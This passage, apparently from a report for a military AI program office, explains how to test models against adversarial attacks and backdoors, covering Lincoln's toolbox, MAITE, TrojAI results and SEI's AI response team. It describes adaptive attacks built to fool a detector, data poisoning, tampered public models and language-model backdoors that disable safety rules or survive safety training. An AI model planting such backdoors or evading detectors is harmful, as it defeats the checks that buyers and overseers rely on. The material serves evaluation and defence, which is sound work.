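The usual search method is projected gradient descent. The computer calculates how the loss responds to each value in the input and moves the input a small step in the direction that raises the loss. If the total change exceeds ε, the computer shrinks it back to that limit. It then repeats the process. This is a white-box attack because it requires the model's parameters.

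The tester then measures accuracy on the N changed inputs:

accuracy(ε) = (1/N) Σ_{i=1}^{N} 1[ f_θ(x_i + δ_i) = y_i ]

The term 1[…] equals 1 when the model's answer is correct and 0 when it is wrong. For worst-case accuracy, δ_i comes from the search. For average-case accuracy, δ_i is a random disturbance, such as sensor noise, chosen without regard to the model.

The two results can differ greatly. Suppose a simple model multiplies each of n input values by a weight of size w, adds up the products and compares the total with a threshold. An attacker who changes every value by ε, choosing each direction to match the sign of its weight, moves the total by nwε. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move it by about √n·wε. A color image 640 pixels square has about 1.2 million values, so the worst change moves the total about 1,100 times as far as a typical random one.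 Real networks are more complicated, but this explains much of why a model can tolerate random noise and still fail against a change too faint to see.

In *Principles for Evaluation of AI/ML Model Performance and Robustness*, a Lincoln report for the department's evaluators, Brown, Curtis and Goodwin (2021) recommend publishing both results, repeating the test at several values of ε, and plotting the accuracies as a "robustness curve". A good model's curve declines gradually. They describe the worst-case curve as a lower bound on the model's robustness, but this is true only if the search found the worst change. If the search stopped too early, the model looks more robust than it is.

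### Lincoln's advice to evaluators

In its 2021 comments to NIST, the laboratory pointed out that a robustness test depends on a requirement set beforehand. For the Army drone, a requirement might be that the detector still finds 70 percent of trucks under a stated attack. Without that number, the manufacturer and the office could look at the same curve and disagree about whether the detector passed. Kratkiewicz and colleagues also found that much of the testing in academic papers was improvised and hard to compare, so they proposed a common toolbox of attacks and a standard interface for testing any AI system.

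Brown and colleagues advise the department to prefer models that still meet the required performance under larger changes to the data, even if they are somewhat less accurate on unaltered data. Whether this preference is worthwhile depends on how often the enemy attacks. Suppose detector A finds 95 percent of ordinary trucks and 40 percent of attacked ones, while detector B finds 90 and 75 percent. If a share q of trucks carries the attack, A finds 95 − 55q percent of all trucks and B finds 90 − 15q percent. B therefore finds more trucks when more than one in eight carries the attack.

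The Lincoln report also recommends that the evaluator use a new test set at the next milestone once a developer has seen the current one. Alternatively, the evaluator can require the developer to deliver the model, then run the test without sharing the data. The drone office needs the delivered model anyway, because testers cannot run a white-box search with only the predicted labels for a fixed set of images.

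### The Responsible AI Toolbox

Soklaski and colleagues describe two free software tools from Lincoln Laboratory. The Responsible AI Toolbox runs the searches, and hydra-zen records how each search was set up. The laboratory offers the toolbox for public download on its code page, *mit-ll-responsible-ai*.

Several attack libraries already existed, including IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. The Lincoln team thought these libraries depended too heavily on research code and were weakened by supporting several machine learning frameworks at once. They built theirs for PyTorch alone and structured the search for a harmful change like an ordinary training loop, except that it adjusts the data and leaves the model fixed. An engineer who can train a PyTorch model can therefore write a new attack with familiar parts and spread the work over many processors.

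In the team's largest example, the software attacks two public classifiers of small photographs, one trained normally and one trained to resist attacks. It tests each with 20 search steps at five limits on the Euclidean size of the change to the image (0, 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 2). A change of size 1, spread evenly over the 3,072 values in an image, moves each value by less than 2 percent of its range. Soklaski and colleagues present the accuracies only as a graph. The example demonstrates the software and is not evidence about any military model.

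The record-keeping may be more useful than the attacks to someone judging a finished test. Hydra-zen saves the complete settings of every run next to its results, so another tester can repeat the run exactly. An office can ask the center to deliver these files, whichever tools it uses.

The team also had to check that the toolbox itself worked, which is difficult when nobody knows the right answer in advance. They tested properties that must always hold, such as that shrinking a change back to the limit twice gives the same result as doing it once. A program generates many varied inputs to look for an exception. A mistake in the shrinking step could let the attack exceed its limit or keep it from reaching the limit, and either would make the reported accuracy wrong.

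### Training a model to resist attacks

The same search can improve a model as well as test it. In adversarial training, the developer attacks each batch of training data and teaches the model the correct answers for the altered inputs:

min_θ E_{(x,y)} [ max_{δ∈Δ} L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

E is the average over the training data. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) did much to establish this approach, and Lincoln's evaluation report and toolbox both build on it. Training with a ten-step search at every update takes roughly 11 times as much computing as ordinary training.

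Developers can avoid most of that computation by training against an attack that takes a single large step, but the model may then learn to defeat only that attack. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) describes this failure in an experiment on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. At about the 13th pass through the data, accuracy against the one-step attack suddenly rose, while accuracy against a ten-step attack collapsed. In the runs that failed in *Fast is better than free* (2020), accuracy against the stronger attack dropped to zero even on the training images. The researchers could rescue some of these models by checking them against the stronger attack during training and stopping when accuracy fell.

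Lincoln researcher Theodoros Tsiligkaridis worked on this problem with Jay Roberts in *Understanding and Increasing Efficiency of Frank-Wolfe Adversarial Training* (2020). They replaced the usual search with the Frank-Wolfe method, which stays within the permitted range and so needs no shrinking step. In their experiments on public images, the total size of the attacks fell when training was about to collapse. They used that signal to choose the number of search steps, which kept training nearly as fast as the one-step method, with less loss of robustness. Lincoln's toolbox also includes a Frank-Wolfe optimizer, which its developers used to generate pictures of what a classifier associates with a label, such as "burrito".

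If the drone's manufacturer trained its detector against a one-step attack and the center tests it with one, the detector may score very well without being robust. The test report should therefore show that accuracy stops falling as the testers add search steps and restart from different points.

### JATIC and MAITE

By 2022, programs across the Defense Department were building their own AI testing tools, which often did not work together, according to *CDAO JATIC* by Kitware, one of the contractors hired to fix the problem. The department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) set up the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC) to supply shared software. Its first call to industry, in November 2022, sought tools for models that classify images or detect objects in them, according to Bennet's *DOD Office Launches Software Prototype Challenge for AI Test and Evaluation*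 (2022).

Lincoln wrote the library that connects the tools. *Technologies for Reliable AI Test and Evaluation* (Hamilton, Botkin and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a way to make tests easier to assemble, and demonstrates it by comparing the accuracy of two vision models on clean and altered images. The library is now called *MAITE* (Modular AI Trustworthy Engineering), and anyone can download it.

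MAITE defines standard formats for datasets, models, alterations and metrics, so tools that follow them work together. It contains no attacks of its own. For the Army drone, an engineer would wrap the detector and a set of labeled aerial images in MAITE's format and call one function to measure accuracy. Running the function again with an alteration added measures accuracy on the changed images. Once the wrapping is done, the engineer can swap in a different manufacturer's detector without rewriting the test.

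Other JATIC contractors supply the alterations. DATAWorks' *Adversarial AI Testing & Evaluation* describes HEART, a version of IBM's attack library adapted for military uses such as drones and surveillance. Kitware's Natural Robustness Toolkit uses models of real sensors to simulate realistic disturbances, according to a list of tools in CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024). HEART therefore suits worst-case tests, while tests with Kitware's toolkit are closer to the average case. Analysts who don't want to write code can run many of these tests through *checkmaite*, an application built on MAITE and available on PyPI.

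The software is still changing. Lincoln made at least eight releases of MAITE in 2025, and Anaconda's *maite* lists a newer one, version 0.9.4. MAITE's *Changelog* lists a March 2024 update that broke compatibility with earlier versions. The tools also have ordinary bugs. NRTK's *v1.0.4* fixed an error in the order in which a MAITE wrapper presented a dataset. Test reports should give the version of every tool, and before a test, testers should confirm that the software reproduces a known accuracy on unaltered images.

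In November 2026 the department renamed JATIC's parent office, CDAO, the Super Intelligence Office, following a presidential order to replace the term "AI" in official use. Vincent (2026) reports in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that the office's head promised existing programs would continue. The office's new website names only two officials, so a program office that wants help with the tools may have to ask the developers directly.

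### Radar, infrared, sonar and radio signals

JATIC's tools and Lincoln's toolbox were designed around images, and neither Brown and colleagues nor Soklaski and colleagues report an attack on a radar, infrared, sonar or radio-signal model. Lincoln and APL have published little on how such attacks perform compared with their work on images. The two laboratories may still have run such attacks. Both Lincoln publications carry Distribution Statement A, which marks defense documents that anyone may read, but the department limits many other documents to government staff and contractors and classifies some. A study of how a working radar's classifier fails could reveal the radar's weaknesses and what the United States knows about enemy missiles. An office with a need to know could ask both laboratories for a list of their restricted reports on the sensor in question.

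One public example concerns the data for such tests. Lincoln analyzed sensor data on hundreds of missile threats and used it to build software that simulates missiles' radar signatures, the patterns they produce in radar returns. MIT Lincoln Laboratory has passed the software to the Missile Defense Agency and to companies, which can use it to generate large sets of signatures for training and testing classifiers. Using one simulator for both purposes is risky, because the classifier can learn the simulator's mistakes and then pass a test that contains the same mistakes. Testers should hold back some data from real missiles for the final test. (Lincoln's role in missile defense also led to a dispute, covered in the section on independence.)

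Another Lincoln project, *Poisoning Cyberattacks to Design of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), deals with data from computer networks. Its goal is to develop a framework for assessing how poisoning attacks affect machine learning in cybersecurity.

Even without published attack results, a tester can work out what an enemy could change for each kind of sensor. The table gives illustrations.

| Sensor | What an enemy could change | What limits the enemy |
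|---|---|---|
| Radar | A vehicle's shape and materials, reflectors placed nearby, false echoes from a transmitter | Size and number of reflectors, transmitter power |
| Infrared camera | Surface temperature, insulation, added heat sources | Fuel or battery life, temperature of the surroundings |
| Sonar | A vessel's own noise, decoys that play sounds | Loudness, battery life, the decoy's speed |
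| Radio receiver | An extra signal sent at the same time | Transmitter power, distance, timing |

A limit on each value of a digital input may have nothing to do with these. Consider a corner reflector, three metal plates joined at right angles that send radar waves back where they came from. Its radar cross-section, the size it appears to have on radar, is

σ = 4πa⁴ / (3λ²)

where a is the length of the edges that meet at the corner and λ is the radar's wavelength. At a wavelength of 3 cm, a reflector with 30 cm edges has a cross-section of about 38 m², so a few of them can look like a large vehicle. They add bright spots to the radar image. A test that allows each pixel to change by only 3 percent would never try them.

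When testing a radio model, the tester might limit the attack signal to 1 percent of the genuine signal's power at the receiver. This limit may greatly understate the threat, because received power falls with the square of distance in open air. An enemy 1 km from the receiver can match the signal of a friendly radio 10 km away with only a hundredth of the transmitting power. The same test overstates the threat in another way if testers add the attack directly to a recording, because this gives the enemy perfect timing and full knowledge of how the signal changes on its way to the receiver.

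Brown and colleagues distinguish between changing a measurement and changing the real phenomenon it records. With speech, for example, a tester can add noise to a recording or have a person repeat the phrase in a noisy room. Altering the recording is cheaper, but they advise also testing the real version where possible. For radar, Lincoln could use its Airborne Radar Testbed, the aircraft that carried the IBM processor over Cape Cod. Such tests seem to have been uncommon. DARPA officials knew of no reported ecosystem that assessed deployed military AI in operation, according to *Military researchers eye project to assess vulnerabilities of artificial intelligence*, a Military & Aerospace Electronics article about the plan for SABER.

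### A model can be robust to the wrong change

Testers must choose which kind of change to limit and how large it may be. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025), a study from outside the four centers, reports results for image classifiers trained against one kind of change and tested against 12. The table shows the percentage of images each model classified correctly.

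| Trained against | Unaltered images | Limit on total change | Limit on each pixel value | Slight warping | Average of 12 attacks | Correct under all 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on total change | 90.0 | 84.0 | 7.6 | 5.3 | 46.0 | 0.5 |
| Limit on each pixel value | 84.5 | 81.7 | 58.4 | 43.5 | 61.7 | 13.2 |
| Slight warping | 83.3 | 77.6 | 1.5 | 69.8 | 45.3 | 1.0 |

A manufacturer could truthfully report that the first model keeps 84 percent accuracy under attack, but an enemy who can choose among the 12 attacks for each image would reduce its accuracy to almost zero. The 46 percent average is also misleading because it applies only if the enemy picks attacks at random. The last column is the best guide if the enemy can see which attack works. However, some of the 12 attacks may be impossible in the field, so the drone office should recompute that column using only the attacks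 in its threat plan.

### Adaptive attacks

Testers can also choose the right kind of change but use a weak attack. Kratkiewicz and colleagues recommended AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, because it often assesses a defense more reliably than the defense's own designers do. AutoAttack is a sensible minimum for a test, but like any standard set of attacks, it may fail against a defense that a tailored attack would beat.

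In an adaptive attack, the testers study the defense and redesign the search to get around it. Suppose the drone's software rounds off pixel values before they reach the detector. Small changes to the image then often have no effect on the loss, so projected gradient descent has no gradient to follow. The testers can run the real software forward but ignore the rounding when calculating the direction of the next step. If the software adds random noise, they can average the gradient over many random draws.

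If the manufacturer adds a second model to flag suspicious images, the attack has to fool both:

max_{δ∈Δ} [ L(f_θ(x + δ), y) − c·D(x + δ) ]

Here D is the suspicion score from the second model, and c sets how much weight the attacker gives to avoiding detection. Testers try several values of c. MITRE's patch detector would need this kind of test before anyone relied on it.

An adaptive test takes skilled people and time, and its result depends on both. A report on the test should name the defenses the testers knew about, describe how they changed the attack for each, and give the hours they spent.

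### Sixty failures in a row

Suppose a center attacks the drone's detector 60 times and fails every time. If the true success rate is p and the attempts are independent, the chance of 60 failures is (1 − p)⁶⁰. The highest rate that the result leaves plausible at 95 percent confidence is the one that makes this chance 5 percent:

(1 − p)⁶⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^{1/60} ≈ 0.049

The attack could therefore still work about one time in 20. At that success rate, an enemy who made 20 attempts would have a 64 percent chance of succeeding at least once. One success in the 60 attempts would raise the upper limit to about 7.7 percent. The next table shows how many straight failures a tester needs for a stronger claim.

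| Straight failures | Highest plausible success rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

The calculation needs independent attempts. Sixty consecutive video frames are closer to one attempt than to 60. Sixty passes with the same panel on the same truck on the same afternoon are better, but they provide little evidence about results on other trucks or in other weather.

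The 5 percent figure also applies only to the attack the testers used. Their 60 attempts may all have repeated the same mistake, whereas an enemy who watches a pattern fail can change it. More attempts with a weak attack make the estimate more precise but no closer to what a capable enemy would achieve. The office should pay for enough repetitions to measure the attacks it already has and reserve part of the budget for a separate team that tries new attacks, learns from each failure and records how long it took to succeed.

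## Checking trained models for hidden backdoors: APL and TrojAI

The tests described so far attack a model whose makers trained it honestly. If someone has planted a backdoor in the drone's detector, the detector could pass all of them and still miss any truck with a certain decal. APL showed that planting a backdoor takes little work. It then helped run TrojAI, a US intelligence program that tested backdoor detection methods between 2020 and 2024.

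### How a backdoor gets into a model

An attacker can plant a backdoor by poisoning a very small share of the training data. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) cites one attack that worked after poisoning 1 percent of the data and others that needed as little as 0.005 percent. In a "clean-label" attack every label is correct, so a developer who inspects the data may see nothing wrong. The attacker may not need access to the developer's computers. Some large public datasets consist of files spread over many websites, and anyone who buys an expired domain can replace the files there.

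The other main way to plant a backdoor is to take a public model, train it further on examples that contain the trigger, and post it for download under a name close to the original. An attacker who can edit the model's parameters can skip most of the training. One method changes a language model using only 15 clean examples and their poisoned versions. In many cases, the trigger then works nearly every time. If a contractor downloads a tampered model and trains it further on aerial photographs, the backdoor may survive.

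Ordinary accuracy tests miss backdoors because the test data do not contain the trigger. Adding decals to some of the Army office's test images helps only if the office guesses the right decal and puts it on the right kind of object. When the TrojAI testers built backdoored models, they often also put the trigger on other objects and labeled those correctly, so that the model would react only to the chosen combination of trigger and object.

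### APL's bull's-eye

Drenkow and colleagues describe how an APL team planted a backdoor of this kind in a common object detector, with a bull's-eye pattern as the trigger. When the pattern appeared with a person, the detector reported a teddy bear. When it appeared with any other object, such as a truck, the detector gave the correct answer, so testing the pattern on those objects would not have revealed the backdoor.

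One researcher trained the backdoor into the model "in a matter of hours", according to Johns Hopkins APL's *APL and the Intelligence Community Tackle Malware in the Age of AI*. Most academic work at the time added triggers to image files, but APL chose one that an attacker could print on a sticker. An adversarial patch works without tampering with the model, but an optimizer has to generate it, whereas a backdoor's trigger can be almost any pattern, including one that looks normal on a military vehicle.

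The demonstration shows that the attack is possible but not how reliable it would be, because Drenkow and colleagues give no success rate and no results for different distances or angles. An office worried about a printed trigger would have to measure these the same way it would for a patch.

### How TrojAI tested detectors

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, announced TrojAI in 2019. IARPA's *TrojAI* gives the example of a model that tells soldiers from civilians by their clothing but has a backdoor that makes it label anyone wearing a military patch a civilian. The program assumed that the buyer has the finished model but cannot see how its maker trained it, which is roughly the Army office's situation.

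Four teams, led by Arm, the International Computer Science Institute, Peraton and SRI International, built the backdoor detectors, which are software that examines models. The drone's detector, by contrast, finds vehicles. NIST, APL, the SEI and Sandia National Laboratories did the testing. NIST ran the test computers and trained many of the models. APL and SEI researchers helped design the models and studied why backdoor detectors failed.

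Each round followed the same steps:

1. The testers trained a set of models and planted backdoors in about half of them. Over the program they made 19,264 models, some with up to 9 billion parameters.
2. They published one part of the set, with labels, so that the teams could develop their software. They kept a test set and a holdout set secret.
3. Each team submitted its backdoor detector as a self-contained software package. According to NIST, the package ran on a machine without a network connection and started afresh for each model.
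4. For each model, the software returned the probability that it contained a backdoor.
5. NIST scored the answers and posted the results on a public leaderboard. Teams could resubmit about every 12 hours, so the testers used the holdout set to check whether anyone had merely tuned the software to the test set.

The original score was cross-entropy. If y is 1 for a backdoored model and 0 for a clean one, and p is the probability that the software returns, the penalty for one model is

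−[ y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p) ]

Always answering 0.5 gives a cross-entropy loss of 0.69 per model. Answering 0.99 for a clean model gives a loss of 4.6, so one confident mistake can outweigh many correct answers. Teams learned to avoid extreme probabilities, which improved their scores without helping them find more backdoors. The program later switched to the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the software gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

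NIST's *TrojAI Test and Evaluation Documentation* lists 27 rounds from June 2020 to December 2024, after an initial "round 0". The first triggers were colored polygons on pictures of traffic signs. The testers later planted up to four triggers in one model, made some triggers work only in a certain place or color, and used filters that tinted the whole image. In the object detection rounds, a trigger could make the model miss a single object, which is what an enemy would want from the drone. Language rounds used words and phrases as triggers. In the cybersecurity rounds, the models looked for malware or hostile network traffic.

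Other rounds tested agents that learn by trial and error. Chace Ashcraft and Kiran Karra of APL had proposed triggers that can occur naturally in an agent's surroundings, and the testers used one in a game where the agent must cross a grid without stepping in lava. A backdoored agent headed for the lava if it saw lava squares in the shape of a cross. In a later simulation, the trigger was other objects moving in formation around a small wheeled robot.

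The testers also published fewer labeled example models as the program went on, from 1,000 for the first image round to 11 for a language-model round in October 2024. A buyer checking one suspicious model has even fewer labeled examples to work from.

### Results by round

Two methods dominated. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the model's parameters without running it. The software computes figures such as the average, spread and eigenvalues of each layer, and a classifier trained on known clean and backdoored models makes the decision. Trigger inversion works backward from the model's behavior. For each possible target label t, the software searches for the smallest pattern that turns ordinary images into t:

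minimize over m and p: E_x [ L(f((1 − m)·x + m·p), t) ] + λ‖m‖₁

Here p is the pattern, m marks where it covers the image x, L is the loss for failing to get label t, and λ sets how strongly the search penalizes large patterns. If one label needs a much smaller pattern than the others, the model may have a backdoor.

The table shows the best AUC that Reese and colleagues list for trigger inversion in each round, and one team's scores for weight analysis. A dash means they list no score.

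| Round | Models | Trigger inversion | Weight analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | Image classifiers | 0.91 | – |
| August 2020 | Image classifiers | 0.91 | – |
| December 2020 | Image classifiers | 0.92 | – |
| February 2021 | Image classifiers | 0.93 | – |
| March 2021 | Sentiment of text | 0.95 | – |
| April 2021 | Sentiment of text | 0.94 | – |
| May 2021 | Names in text | 0.92 | – |
| September 2021 | Question answering | 0.92 | – |
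| January 2022 | Language, summary round | 0.92 | – |
| August 2022 | Object detectors | 0.96 | – |
| September 2022 | Image classifiers | 0.86 | – |
| December 2022 | Malware in PDF files | – | 0.99 |
| February 2023 | Object detectors | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| July 2023 | Agents on a grid | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| August 2023 | Question answering | – | 0.95 |
| August 2023 | Agents on a grid, random layout | 1.00 | 0.95 |
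| November 2023 | Malware in Android apps | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| February 2024 | Hostile network traffic | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| April 2024 | Large language models | 1.00 | – |

The February 2023 row is the most relevant to the drone. Weight analysis did poorly on that round's object detectors and took about 34 hours to run, compared with about 10 minutes for the same pipeline in the PDF round. Trigger inversion did much better, but it also takes a lot of computation and assumes the trigger is small and consistent.

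The teams did a lot of retuning to keep their scores steady. When the testers ran software from one image round on the models of another, much of it did considerably worse, though some teams' later versions transferred better. Moving to a new kind of model took the teams significant work. A good TrojAI score is therefore weak evidence of how well the same software would do on the drone's detector without adjustment.

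The perfect score for language models also calls for caution, because the test set had only 12 models. If half were clean and the software flagged none of them, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 39 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. The backdoors were also unusually easy to find, because the models had memorized the triggers. A model with the trigger "mercury laboratory thermometer" would finish the phrase after seeing only the first word.

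Every trigger in that round had to work more than 95 percent of the time. SEI researchers reran the four best submissions on 12 models with less reliable triggers, and in the worst case the software did no better than guessing. In a similar test on question-answering models, the typical submission's AUC fell by less than 0.05. A decal that works half the time might be enough for an enemy with many trucks, so an office should ask whether the models used to test a backdoor detector included some with weak backdoors.

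### What the program concluded

The final report, published in January 2026, calls trigger inversion arguably the program's most successful method, especially for larger models. Weight analysis is fast but works less well on larger models and when there are few known examples to learn from.

False alarms were a problem throughout. Clean models can learn shortcuts from their data, such as associating cows with grass, and some of these behave much like planted triggers. Reese and colleagues call them "natural trojans". An enemy can exploit them even though nobody planted them, so the buyer still has reason to fix them.

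Removing a backdoor without damaging the model remains unsolved. TrojAI scored attempts by fidelity:

fidelity = (ASR_before − ASR_after) / ASR_before × accuracy_after / accuracy_before

ASR is the attack success rate. A score of 1 means the trigger no longer works and the model is as accurate as before. One method reached 0.97 on image classifiers, but the best entry on a language-model leaderboard reproduced in the report scored 0.52. Program manager Kristopher Reese told AFCEA that training a smaller model to imitate the suspect one was "pretty reliable" at removing some triggers, and hoped the program would lead to a commercial antivirus for AI models. The final report, however, warns that nobody can be certain a repaired model is clean.

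### APL's tool for making backdoored models

Testing a backdoor detector requires backdoored models. In *The TrojAI Software Framework* (2020), Karra, Ashcraft and Fendley describe free APL software that adds triggers to datasets and trains large numbers of models on them. They used it on classifiers of handwritten digits and found that the type of trigger, the share of poisoned data and the number of examples in each training step all affected whether the models learned the backdoor.

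They then ran Neural Cleanse, a well-known trigger-inversion method, on the backdoored models. It found anomalies in about 18 percent of them. TrojAI's later entries did far better on harder models, but this older result shows why a buyer should not assume that a published method will work on new models.

### Showing the trigger to a person

Trigger inversion usually produces a blur of color that means little to an analyst. The SEI's Feature Embeddings Using Diffusion (FEUD) tries to turn it into a recognizable picture. It first searches for a pattern that makes the model choose the target label, while steering away from features that naturally belong to that label. A second model describes this rough pattern in words, and an image generator uses the pattern and the description to draw a clearer version. Moore and Shriver have published the code.

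In March 2024, FEUD came second of four successful entries in a competition at an IEEE conference on secure machine learning, according to MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes*. The organizers had planted 16 backdoors in one image classifier and kept four of the triggers secret. They showed the contestants' pictures to 100 people, who had to pick the trigger from eight options.

For the 12 triggers that the contestants knew, people shown FEUD's pictures chose the right answer about 45 percent of the time on average, compared with 12.5 percent for guessing. They recognized a clownfish patch 92 percent of the time and a fork 85 percent, but an apple only 3 percent and a wood-grain texture 5 percent. FEUD's makers had designed it for patches, and most of the other entries also did poorly on textures. Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024) concluded in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*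 that helping people diagnose backdoors reliably remains difficult.

Contestants already knew that the model had backdoors, so the competition did not measure whether FEUD can tell a backdoored model from a clean one. In Carnegie Mellon University's *Meet the Trojan-Hunting SEI Researchers Improving Computer Vision*, Shriver calls the work "very experimental". An office could still use FEUD after a detector flags a model, to get an idea of what trigger to print and test.

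### Large language models

A language model can take almost any text as input, so there are too many possible triggers to search. Purdue University researchers in TrojAI searched for the attacker's intended output instead. Their method, BAIT, tries each word fragment in the model's vocabulary as the start of a reply and checks whether the model assigns unusually high probability to the words that follow. If the attacker has trained the model to produce a fixed sentence, supplying the first fragment tends to make the model produce the rest. On 125 models, BAIT averaged an AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.61 for adapted older methods.

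*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes another scanner, which extracts poisoned examples a model has memorized and looks for repeated strings. It caught 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest current systems have. The scanner may miss triggers that depend on context.

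Both methods are weaker when the attacker avoids fixed phrases. SEI researchers have planted backdoors that make a model ignore its safety rules when it encounters a particular subject, such as computer science. Reese and colleagues write that such triggers make traditional detection methods obsolete. They also cite research in which backdoors survived standard safety training, and training against attacks sometimes taught a model to recognize its trigger better.

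Looking inside the model gives mixed results. TrojAI's testers trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of 40 language models and could usually tell when a backdoor was active, with a median AUC of 0.993. But they needed examples containing the trigger, which a buyer would not have. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) reports on models with a backdoor that switches their output language. The trigger used many of the same components that normally control the output language, so an inspector looking for a separate, suspicious part of the model may not find one.

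Comparing a model with the original version it came from is more promising. Reese and colleagues found that having the original made detection significantly easier, because testers can examine only the changes. Two papers from November 2026, *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* and *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, apply this approach to language models. The comparison cannot expose a backdoor already in the original.

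### Why most alarms may be false

Suppose a backdoor detector catches 90 percent of backdoored models and wrongly flags 5 percent of clean ones. An agency uses it on 10,000 models, of which 1 in 100 has a backdoor. The software flags 90 of the 100 backdoored models and 495 of the 9,900 clean ones, so only 90 of its 585 alarms, about 15 percent, are right. In general, if b is the share of models with backdoors, s the share of those that the software catches and f the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are right is

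s·b / [ s·b + f·(1 − b) ]

| Models with a backdoor | Alarms that are right, 5% false-alarm rate | Alarms that are right, 1% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (as in TrojAI) | 95% | 99% |
| 1 in 10 | 67% | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 15% | 48% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% | 8% |

Nobody knows what share of military models contain backdoors. Reese and colleagues report that experiments with TrojAI methods on models in public repositories found no coordinated attacks, so even 1 in 100 may be too high an estimate for an ordinary download. The share may exceed 1 in 100 among models from a supplier that an enemy has reason to target.

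The software in this example is also better than much of what TrojAI produced. If the scores of clean and backdoored models follow bell curves of equal width, catching 90 percent of backdoored models with 5 percent false alarms corresponds to an AUC of about 0.98. With an AUC of 0.93, the best for object-detection models in February 2023, software would catch about 67 percent at the same false-alarm rate, and only 12 percent of the models it flagged would have backdoors.

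Small tests cannot measure a scanner's false-alarm rate precisely. The language-model scanner that flagged none of 13 clean models could still have a false-alarm rate of 21 percent. At that rate, if 1 model in 100 had a backdoor, about 4 percent of the models it flagged would actually have one.

A pass from the detector is more informative in this example. Of the 9,415 models it passes, 10 have backdoors, or about 1 in 940, compared with 1 in 100 before screening. An attacker who has tested a backdoor against the same software can eliminate that improvement.

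### What the Army office should do

The cheapest protection comes before any scan. The drone contract should require the manufacturer to name the original model and where it came from, list the sources of training data, and hand over the original along with the finished detector. The office can then check that the original matches the publisher's copy, and testers can compare the two versions. (The next section covers what to do if a published model turns out to be tampered with.)

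The office should then ask a center to measure the scan's false-alarm rate on models like the office's. Testers could train clean copies of the drone's detector from different random starting points, plant decal backdoors in others, and scan them all. Showing that the rate is below 1 percent would take 299 clean copies without a false alarm, as calculated in the previous section, and that may cost more than the scan is worth. APL is well suited to this work because it makes the software for building such models and helped run TrojAI. The SEI also has relevant experience.

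If the scan raises an alarm, the office should test further before deciding whether to reject the drone. Testers should recover the suspected trigger, print it, and place it on trucks alongside a random pattern, as in the flight plan for patches. A second backdoor detector of a different type also helps. If its errors were independent of the first one's, a second alarm would raise the chance of a real backdoor from 15 to 77 percent. The true figure is probably lower, because a natural shortcut in a clean model could set off both detectors.

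If the printed trigger hides trucks, the manufacturer has to fix the detector whether or not anyone planted the flaw. The safest repair is to retrain a trusted original model on checked data. Removing the trigger from the existing model is cheaper, but the office should then repeat both the scan and the flights. If the scan finds nothing, the office should still keep a second sensor or a human check on the road, because the software may have missed a trigger.

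## Reporting and fixing flaws: the Software Engineering Institute's AI response team

When testers find a weakness in the drone's detector, they report it to the Army office and usually to the manufacturer. Other companies and allied forces may use products built on the same model, but they don't hear about it. Since 1988 the SEI's CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) has passed warnings about ordinary software flaws to the people who have to act on them. The SEI set up its AI Security Incident Response Team (AISIRT) to do the same for AI.

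### From CERT/CC to AISIRT

CERT/CC practices coordinated vulnerability disclosure, which means reporting a flaw privately to those who can fix it, then publishing it after an agreed time. According to CERT/CC's *CVD Guide*, the center's original charter also included doing research and serving as a model for other response teams.

In 2021, before the Software Engineering Institute (SEI) had an AI response team, its staff asked in a set of slides, *On Managing Vulnerabilities in AI/ML Systems*, what would happen if machine learning flaws received CVE identifiers, the numbers the security industry uses to refer to individual flaws. By the summer of 2023, SEI researchers were seeing a steady rise in attacks on AI systems and attacks that used AI, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Share Lessons from the World's First AI Security Incident Response Team* (2024). The new team began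 partial operations that August and was fully operational in October, before SEI announced it on November 28.

Greg Touhill, who directs the SEI's CERT Division, gave a further reason in the Federal News Network interview *A leading research group takes on the artificial intelligence cyber threat question*. An AI system may combine several programming languages and several companies' cloud services, making it very hard to tell an attack from a defect. If the model keeps learning, investigators may never be able to recreate the moment when it failed. Touhill added that some of the reported problems were "self-inflicted wounds" by developers who had skipped good engineering practice in a race to market.

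AISIRT has four parts: incident response, a set of tools for discovering flaws, a framework for managing them, and a service that tracks new threats. According to its leader, Lauren McIlvenny, and Touhill, the staff includes system administrators, network engineers, machine learning practitioners and threat researchers, with outside specialists as needed. The team lead must be able to explain technical findings to the people they affect. McIlvenny expected at least 20 percent of this structure to change.

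Descriptions of what the team covers differ. Carnegie Mellon University announced that it would cover all sorts of AI systems, the most important being those in critical sectors such as defense. At the 2024 RSA security conference, McIlvenny and Touhill described a focus on systems that defense and national security organizations use or are interested in. In practice, the two areas overlap because the military runs a lot of commercial software. Touhill said the CERT accepts reports from government, industry and consumers and shares information with more than 3,900 companies.

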